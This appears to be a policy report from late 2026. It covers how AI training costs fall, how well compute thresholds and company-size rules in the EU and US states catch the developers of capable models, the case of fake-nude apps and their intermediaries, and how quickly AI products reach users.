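The result's capabilities depend mostly on the underlying model. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and gives a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on their questions. For cyberattack skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven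 months. The UK's AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). People can also remove the safeguards on open-weight models.

Not everybody can run the best of these models at home. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes, while a top gaming card holds 32 gigabytes. Someone who wants to use K3 has to rent a cluster or pay a hosting company. Smaller models fit on a gaming card. Epoch AI found that a single card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025, and small models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmark tests, so the practical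 gap may be longer.

A small team can build a product on someone else's model without training one. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 requests a day, with 1,000 tokens in each request and 500 in each answer. The developer would pay about $170 a month using V4 Flash and about $12,000 using GPT-5.5. That price gap helps explain why open-weight models have spread. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer compares using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods".

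The cheaper models can perform well. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that an updated V4 Flash came within one point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a combined index of benchmarks. V4 Flash's licence also allows free commercial use. One person can use an existing model to build something widely used, as the programmer Peter Steinberger did with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper

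By Karpathy's figures, training GPT-2 took 32 chips for 168 hours, or 5,376 chip-hours at $8 each, while the $73 run took 24 chip-hours at $3 each. Judging by peak speeds, each newer chip also did about eight times as much work in an hour. Cheaper and faster hardware therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 21. Better software and data cut it by a further factor of about 28, or 1.6 a year over seven years.

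Estimates for larger models are much higher. Epoch AI calculates from its index that developers need about one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind this method, checks the result more directly by looking for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute.

One likely reason for the difference is that some inventions improve efficiency more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer kinds of network trained with different amounts of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Switching to transformers and finding a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the estimated efficiency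 gains from 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. If these estimates are right, companies with huge budgets have benefited most from better algorithms, and a small team should not expect its costs to fall as fast. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³, which is 100,000 times as many.

Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and synthetic examples aimed at particular skills, often written by stronger models. Distillation is an extreme case. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an older language model's ability for about 3% of the original training compute. These savings depend on somebody having already paid to train the stronger model. Reusing open weights saves even more because the new team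 pays nothing towards the original training.

Running a model has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributes the fall to competition and to better chips and algorithms. It also notes that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run.

### How long the price takes to fall

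Suppose it costs C dollars today to train a model with some capability, a team can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of k every year. After t years the cost is C/kᵗ. The team can afford the model when this equals B, which gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

If the model costs $100 million and the team has $1 million, C/B is 100. The team has to wait 4.2 years at k = 3 and 2 years at k = 10. Doubling the team's budget would shorten the wait by about eight months at k = 3, so the wait depends much more on k than on the budget.

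Nobody knows k well. An often-cited 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found that the pretraining compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, found rates from 16-fold to 60-fold a year using models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold.

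| Estimate | k, with 80% range where given | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10²³ operations | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Karpathy's cost for matching GPT-2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, from its index | 6 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI, forecast for one year | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.5 (0.9 to 6.6) |

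The estimates vary so much partly because few companies reveal how much compute they used, so researchers often have to estimate a trend from a handful of models. Some statistical methods also assume that every lab has equally good software at any given time, which is false. Correcting for that could lower the rate in one of Epoch AI's own estimates by as much as a factor of nine. Training after the pretraining stage is even harder to measure. Based on the table, two to five years seems a fair estimate of the wait, though one year or seven would not be very surprising.

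Apart from Karpathy's figure, these estimates measure operations, not money. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If rents reflect that improvement, a k of 10 becomes 13 and the two-year wait falls to 1.8 years. But strong demand had pushed up the hourly rent for a chip by about 30% in 2026. If rents kept rising at that rate, k would be 7.7 and the wait would be 2.3 years. A team that also had to pay for experiments costing nine times as much as the final run would wait three years at k = 10.

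*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and considers what happens if this continues. Governments that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, or on legal thresholds for training compute, would probably lose control if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A top gaming card running for a year might manage 2 × 10²¹ operations, and Kimi K2.5 took about 2,900 times as many. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, that gap would close in three and a half years. At a factor of 3 it would take a little over seven years, and at 1.6, the software rate implied by Karpathy's small model, it would take 17. These figures ignore the card's limited memory, and nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 is catastrophically dangerous. But the threat to this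 kind of monitoring depends heavily on whether the fast rates apply to small-scale training.

### The frontier is getting more expensive

A small team that wants to match the frontier faces a rising cost. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the estimated cost of the most expensive single training run grew about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, roughly doubling every year.

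The cost formula can include this growth. If frontier runs become g times as expensive each year, the frontier run of L years ago cost C/gᴸ at the time and would cost C/(gᴸ × kᴸ) now. Setting that equal to the team's budget gives its lag:

L = ln(C/B) / (ln(k) + ln(g))

With C at $500 million, B at $1 million, k at 10 and g at 2, the lag is about 2.1 years. It grows by almost three months every year because the leaders keep spending more while the team's budget stays the same. Even so, any particular ability keeps getting cheaper for the team.

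Total spending has risen much faster than the cost of a single run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build.

Only a few organisations can spend on that scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together had computing power equivalent to about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Training nanochat takes eight H100s for a few hours. According to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), the United Nations panel found that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers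 and China about 15%. China is a distant second, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world.

Even so, the five big developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies that rent chips to almost anyone. But the big developers' share could grow. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Small teams would then compete for a shrinking share of the chips, and rental prices might rise further.

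Better methods may not make up for a shortage of compute. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. It thought that the leaders were at least as likely to invent something important, and that they could copy other labs' methods too. Distillation helps labs with less compute more, but it probably reduces the compute they need by a factor of several, which is not enough to close a tenfold gap. Leading companies can also keep their best models to themselves so that other labs can't distil them.

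Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence that a company with far less computing power than its American rivals can compete with them. In results Moonshot published for 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, although a developer's own choice of tests usually flatters its model. Moonshot is also well funded, so K3's results are weak evidence of what a small team could train.

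### Where the makers are still few

The old assumption that makers are few and known still holds for frontier training, and rising costs are making it safer. It also mostly holds for models a few months behind. A regulator could list the companies that train these models, though many are in China, where American and European agencies have little power.

Small teams do not have to wait the years that the formula gives for training to become cheap, however. An open-weight model with comparable ability usually appears within months, because a large company has paid to train it and given it away. How much small teams can do therefore depends on a few companies' decisions about what to publish, and those decisions change. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were the way forward, but the company has since moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved from closed models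 to open ones after DeepSeek's success. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their models, small teams would keep the ones they already had but would fall behind much faster.

Anyone can train a small model from scratch, and regulators have little reason to track down everyone who does while the results resemble GPT-2. Distillation is more worrying for narrow skills, because a few people with a few thousand dollars can copy part of a much larger model's ability. The owner of a closed model has some chance of noticing the millions of questions and blocking the account, but a team can distill an open-weight model without anyone else knowing.

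The claim about small teams is strongest for fine-tuning, which costs so little and leaves so little trace that no agency could keep a list of everyone who does it. This matters for at least one kind of harm, because the United Nations panel found that people can make small open models as persuasive as frontier ones. A regulator could act before a company publishes a model's weights, or punish harmful uses afterwards, but has few chances to intervene in between.

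Products also have too many makers to count, but the supplier of a closed model can cut off a product that runs on it. If a hosting company cuts off a developer who uses open weights, the developer can move to another host or run the model on rented chips.

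## Deciding whom to regulate when many can build

A government that can't list everyone who builds with AI can still choose whom to hold responsible. It can set requirements for the model, or place duties on the company that developed it or on whoever puts it to use. It can also act through intermediaries that builders and users depend on, such as cloud providers, model-hosting sites, app stores and payment firms.

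### The model

Laws that target models usually rely on a compute threshold, which applies duties to models trained with more than a stated number of operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Lighter duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, begin at 10²³ operations, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

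When the Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, but they can't know a model's test scores until it exists. A compute threshold also spares small developers. At the chip prices used earlier, 10²⁵ operations cost about $25 million, so a ten-person firm won't reach that level by accident. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter for deciding which models a regulator should examine more closely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold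 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes compute as most useful as an initial metric, because better data and new designs can make a model more capable without any extra compute.

Critics think compute thresholds leave too many dangerous models unregulated. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) pointed out that the largest models of the time could already help with harmful activities, yet none reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because small specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. Reuel and Undheim expect developers to train several products, each just below the threshold. They also objected that EU legislators had left no way to revise the EU threshold, but the final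 AI Act lets the Commission change it.

### What the thresholds catch

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a good test of the critics' case. Its training used a little over half the compute needed to reach the EU threshold, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above it. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 21 points higher on the capabilities index. A regulator who looked only at compute would have examined GPT-4o but not the more capable Kimi K2.5.

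The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so Kimi K2.5 could still be covered. But in February 2026 the Commission had ranked the detailed criteria for such decisions low among its tasks for the year, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Moonshot is not a small team, so the example supports the critics' point about efficient models much better than it supports the fear that tiny teams will train dangerous models from scratch.

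It is hard to say how many models the thresholds cover. Epoch AI's public list, which seems to stop in mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that might be. CSIS, also using Epoch AI's data, counted only about 18 in May 2026. CSIS put Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶, but Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 below that threshold, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and Claude Opus 4 above it, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶.

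These disagreements arise because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates some of the figures from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could change whether GPT-4.5 falls above or below the American threshold. Regulators can demand the true figure, but outsiders can't easily tell when a company has failed to declare a model.

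The number of models above compute thresholds will probably grow fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. If the Commission's evaluation unit still had 36 staff then, 165 models would mean four or five per person.

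Raising the threshold would keep the workload down but miss more of the efficient models that worry critics. Epoch AI's middle scenario for 2030 has only 11 new models that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Suppose a law starts with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and lawmakers want to keep covering either models with the same ability or only the largest models. The table uses two of the efficiency estimates given earlier and Epoch AI's projection that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year.

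| What the threshold should keep covering | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| The same ability, if the compute it needs falls threefold a year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| The same ability, if the compute it needs falls tenfold a year | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Only the largest models | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, the two aims require thresholds that differ by a factor of about 190 to 2,100. A rising threshold suits new dangers, since these will probably appear first in the largest models. It does much less about a known danger, such as skill at designing weapons, as that skill spreads to models trained with less compute. A falling threshold would follow the skill for a while, but would eventually cover thousands of harmless models too. Compute is therefore a good way to find the leading developers, as its defenders argue, but critics are right that it is a poor way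 to track a particular ability.

### The company

A law can instead apply to companies above a certain size. California's SB 53 combines a size threshold with a compute threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a big company from avoiding the stricter duties by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each model and reporting serious incidents.

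New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same scope. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In response to DeepSeek-R1, an earlier version included a clause for distilled models that cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators dropped the clause because developers could find other ways to make small models powerful.

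| Law | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | In force; enforcement began in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
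| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California and adds independent audits | Starts on 1 January 2027; audits a year later |

New York's amendments to the RAISE Act set fines only for large developers, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the State Senate's text. These developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the cost of supervision. Registration is open, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which requires audits, on 6 July. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires such audits.

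In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies that spend above some amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year, rather than individual models. They argue that many of the risks come from how a company works as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and uses unreleased models. This approach suits the problem of internal deployment because the duties would apply before any particular model existed. If 15 companies made 200 models, a regulator could also deal with the 15 companies instead of each model separately.

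Revenue is easy to check but is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory with no product has no revenue, and one that earned its first $2 billion in 2027 would become "large" only in 2028. Spending is a better guide. A Michigan bill, still at an early stage when CSIS reviewed it in June 2026, would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on all their models over 12 months. Judging by their spending on research computing, MiniMax and Z.ai would probably meet both conditions if Michigan could apply the law to them.

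Any size test misses small companies by design. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53, warning that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

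### The use

Rules on use apply to whoever uses AI for a particular purpose, regardless of who built it. Since August 2026, for example, anyone in the EU who publishes a deepfake has had to disclose it, and a shop that uses AI cameras to read customers' emotions has had to tell them. An Illinois law makes employers responsible if the AI they use in hiring discriminates against applicants.

This approach doesn't depend on compute or revenue, so it still covers an efficient new model. It also covers harms that nobody could find by inspecting a model. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety "is not a model property" because the harm of an output depends on its context. For example, the same email asking for a password might come from a company's technical support or from a thief.

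But regulating users requires finding them. Curl and Rozenshtein point to research on crime showing that the certainty of punishment deters people much more than its severity. A shop has an address and a reputation to lose, while a fraudster who uses AI to imitate voices tries to stay untraceable. The authorities may not be ready to supervise even the shops. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would act as the single contact point for supervision, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

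### The intermediary

When there are too many builders and users to supervise, a government can regulate the supply of something they all need. AI chips are the clearest case, because no one can train a large model without them. Curl and Rozenshtein report that Nvidia has 80% to 95% of the market for AI chip design, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for making them. But a chip shortage hampers medical research as much as weapons research, and it gives buyers a reason to develop alternatives or get by with fewer chips.

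Cloud providers know more about what their customers are doing. American presidents tried in 2021 and 2023 to make them identify foreign customers who rent large amounts of computing power, but President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have put similar duties on the operators of computing clusters. Such checks can reveal a frontier training run on rented chips, but they would not pick out someone who rents eight chips for an afternoon to fine-tune a model, because thousands of ordinary customers do the same.

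Hosting sites, app stores and payment firms become involved later, when a developer wants to reach the public and earn money. They can act within hours and across borders. They can also make mistakes, and a business that loses its card payments may have no court to appeal to. A government that relies on these firms gives more power to already powerful companies.

### Three developers under the four approaches

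Suppose a large American company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $5 billion a year. A ten-person firm in Chicago fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 with 10²² operations to rank job applicants and sells the software in Illinois and Germany. An anonymous person in a country with little interest in cooperating uses a free image model to run a website that makes fake nudes.

| Developer | Model rules | Company rules | Use rules | Intermediaries |
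|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | Caught in the EU and the US | Caught | Caught for its own products | Partly; it may own its data centres |
| Ten-person firm | Escapes | Escapes | Caught | Can cut it off, but rarely have to check it |
| Anonymous individual abroad | Escapes | Escapes | Breaks the law, but is hard to find | Can cut off the site until it moves |

The ten-person firm's fine-tuning is far below the EU's one-third guideline, so the firm doesn't become the provider of a new model. The firm also appears to fall outside California's law, which defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. That law is slightly less clear, though, because it counts the original training together with any fine-tuning, which could be read to cover a firm that adapts a model above 10²⁶ operations.

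Rules on use cover the Chicago firm and its customers because hiring is a regulated activity. The Illinois law applies to the employers who use the software. In Germany, the firm will have a provider's duties once the EU's postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027. This seems reasonable, since the danger comes from unfair hiring, not the model's size. For the individual abroad, only intermediaries offer much hope of quick action, and fake-nude apps have been a test of how much they can do.

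### Apps that make fake nudes

In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, a $50 program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic fake nude. The programmer withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies kept circulating. Since 2022, open-weight image models have made such tools much easier to build. An operator can offer a free model through a website or a Telegram bot and charge for each picture.

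Fine-tuning lets people target one person. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer, which is too little computation to reach any compute threshold.

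Small operators reach very large audiences this way. The research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers of fake nudes in September 2023 alone. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 such websites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. It estimated that they might earn up to $36 million a year, or roughly $420,000 each. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photographs. The apps had been downloaded 705 million times, though many were general face-swapping or picture-editing apps that most people presumably wanted for something else.

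The victims of AI-generated fake nudes include many schoolgirls. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo made such images of girls they knew, and a youth court later gave 15 children a year's probation. Rules on use worked there in that the police could identify the users, but the app reportedly involved, ClothOff, stayed in business.

Suing the operators has had mixed results. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of the most popular websites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. Several of the defendants were anonymous. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible from California, and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. Blocking access from California does not help victims elsewhere, and Indicator still found its 85 sites that summer.

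An operator based abroad can be hard to bring to court, as the ClothOff case shows. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind the app after classmates used it on a picture taken when she was 14. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe a brother and sister in Belarus run it. Months later the lawyers were still trying to deliver the court papers.

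These operators depend heavily on large companies. Of Indicator's 85 sites, 62 used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 let people sign in with a Google account. In the first two weeks of 2025, a researcher counted more than 8,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms for CrushAI, a group of apps that got about 90% of its traffic from Facebook and Instagram. Meta removed advertisements and accounts, but the advertiser kept opening new ones. In June 2025, Meta filed a lawsuit in Hong Kong against the company behind CrushAI.

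Intermediaries can have a large effect when they act. MrDeepfakes, the best-known website for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed permanently in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. The same month, Civitai, a site that hosts image models, banned models made to depict real people under pressure from payment companies. Apple removed 28 apps after the Tech Transparency Project's report, and Google suspended others. Most of these actions followed bad publicity, though. The app stores had a chance to reject these apps earlier, because they review every app before listing it.

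The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made part of this voluntary action mandatory. Under the Act, publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, is a federal crime, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement. The Act doesn't give victims a right to sue.

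In 2026 an Ohio man who had made and shared fake images of women he knew became the first person convicted under the criminal part of the Act. Like the boys in Almendralejo, he used AI tools that other people had supplied.

The removal duty helps a victim who knows where an image is, without anyone having to find out who made it or with which model. It does less about images that pupils share in private messages. It probably doesn't cover a website that makes a fake nude and sends it only to the customer, because such a site isn't mainly a place for users' posts and may publish nothing itself. The Act also makes it a crime to publish such an image or threaten to, but not to make one.

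The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images deals with this gap by targeting the tool. Its rule on safeguards also matters for large providers, after the trouble with xAI's Grok image tool. Since 2 December 2026, European authorities have been able to act against a company that sells a fake-nude app even if nobody has posted a picture. They still have to find the people running ClothOff, or persuade the firms hosting it to stop.

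## How quickly a new system reaches people

Fake-nude apps gained millions of users within a few years because they spread through websites, app stores and social networks that people already used. Large AI companies have the same advantage on a much bigger scale, and can offer a new system to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Those people take much longer to start using it every day or to reorganise their work around it.

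### From release to dependence

A company releases a system when it first lets outsiders use it. A person has access once they can start using it. First use means trying it, and regular use means it has become a habit or part of a job. People or organisations depend on a system when they would struggle to do without it.

People can use a new system as soon as it is released, but only if the company allows it. Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model on 28 October 2026 and at first restricted it to trusted cyber defenders, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Consumers had to pay to use another new model, Gemini 4 Argon.

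Most people who try a new system don't become regular users, even after a very successful launch. Meta released Muse, an assistant that carries out tasks for its users, in the United States and Canada in September 2026. *Meta AI助手Muse上线40天美国下载量破千万，仅11款应用曾达成该纪录* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Americans downloaded it 10.2 million times in 40 days, and that only 11 other apps had ever done as well. But only 30% of American users came back a week after installing it, and 23% after two weeks. Rival AI apps averaged 19% and 16%.

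Dependence is the hardest stage to measure. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Organisations become dependent in a different way, for example when they no longer employ anyone who can do the work without AI.

### Why access can be immediate

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so a new user needs only a browser and an internet connection. Nobody has to manufacture, ship or install a copy. OpenAI does need enough computing power to answer everyone. Google's chief executive told investors in July 2026 that Google was still short of computing power (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

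When an AI company updates a model on its servers, users get the new version without doing anything. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, its users found a different model in the same chat window. Enough of them objected that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Boeing, by contrast, needed about two years to get fewer than 400 of its 737 MAX aircraft into service. Reaching everyone at once is partly a choice, because an AI company can also send an update to 1% of its users first and watch for problems.

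Companies can also switch on a feature inside an app that people already have. Google expanded AI Mode, which answers search queries in the style of a chatbot, to most of the world in October 2025. By the following July it had more than a billion monthly users. Gemini is Google's 14th product with a billion users, according to *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'* (Kanchwala, 2026), so the company has many other products where it can add AI. Meta spent 39% of its October advertising budget on Muse and promoted it inside apps that 3.6 billion people use every day.

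| Launch | Numbers reached | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Threads, Meta's social network (July 2023) | 100 million in five days | Sign-ups, using existing Instagram accounts |
| ChatGPT's new image generator (March 2025) | 130 million in about ten days | People who made a picture, according to OpenAI |
| Muse (September 2026) | 10.2 million in 40 days | Downloads in the United States |
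| ChatGPT (November 2022) | 100 million in two months | Estimated monthly users |
| AI Mode (worldwide from October 2025) | 1 billion in nine months | Monthly users of a feature in Google's search engine |

Of these, only ChatGPT started without a large existing audience. The image generator reached more people in ten days than ChatGPT had in its first two months, because hundreds of millions of people already had the app. A regulator estimating how fast a new capability could spread should therefore look at the company's existing products as well as the capability.

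One model can also be used in thousands of other companies' products. Four million developers had built something with OpenAI's models by October 2025, according to *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025), and Pichai says more than 9 million build with Google's each month. Software that connects directly to Google's models was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by autumn 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. A flaw in a model can therefore turn up in products whose users have never heard of the model. Developers can often delay this by choosing a dated version of the model, which the provider leaves unchanged until retiring it.

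People can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's servers. Gemma 4, a family of Google models small enough to run on personal devices, was downloaded more than 300 million times between April and July 2026. The number of users could be lower, because automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, or higher, because one download can serve thousands of users and anyone can pass on a copy without Google knowing.

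### What the user counts measure

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023. The table shows its growth since March 2025, beside that of Google's Gemini app.

| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 500 million | 350 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 650 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | More than 750 million |
| July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion | 950 million |
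| September 2026 | 1.2 billion, perhaps including other OpenAI products | More than 1 billion |

ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users in 2025 (Digital Watch, *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, 2025). Google's Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users that year (9to5Google, *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers*, 2025) and passed one billion in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026).

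The two columns aren't directly comparable. Someone who opens an app one day a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one in four weekly counts, so a billion weekly users is more impressive than a billion monthly users.

The last ChatGPT figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, and The Information reported on 28 July that it was close to a billion, seven months behind OpenAI's target. Two months later OpenAI reported about 200 million more. Some of this may be real growth, since students go back to school in September. But OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include users of products other than ChatGPT.

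The ChatGPT mobile app passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, sooner than any app before it, according to the research firm Sensor Tower (cited in TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). The app was three years old at the time, whereas Facebook took more than eight years to reach a billion.

Daily figures are harder to find. Court documents put Gemini's daily users at about 35 million in March 2025, a tenth of its monthly users. According to Pichai, daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, while monthly users roughly doubled, from 450 million to 950 million. So occasional users were probably starting to use Gemini more often. Sensor Tower (2026) likewise projected that the time people spend in generative AI apps would more than double in a year.

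### Slower change at work

Work has changed less. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that this share had not risen.

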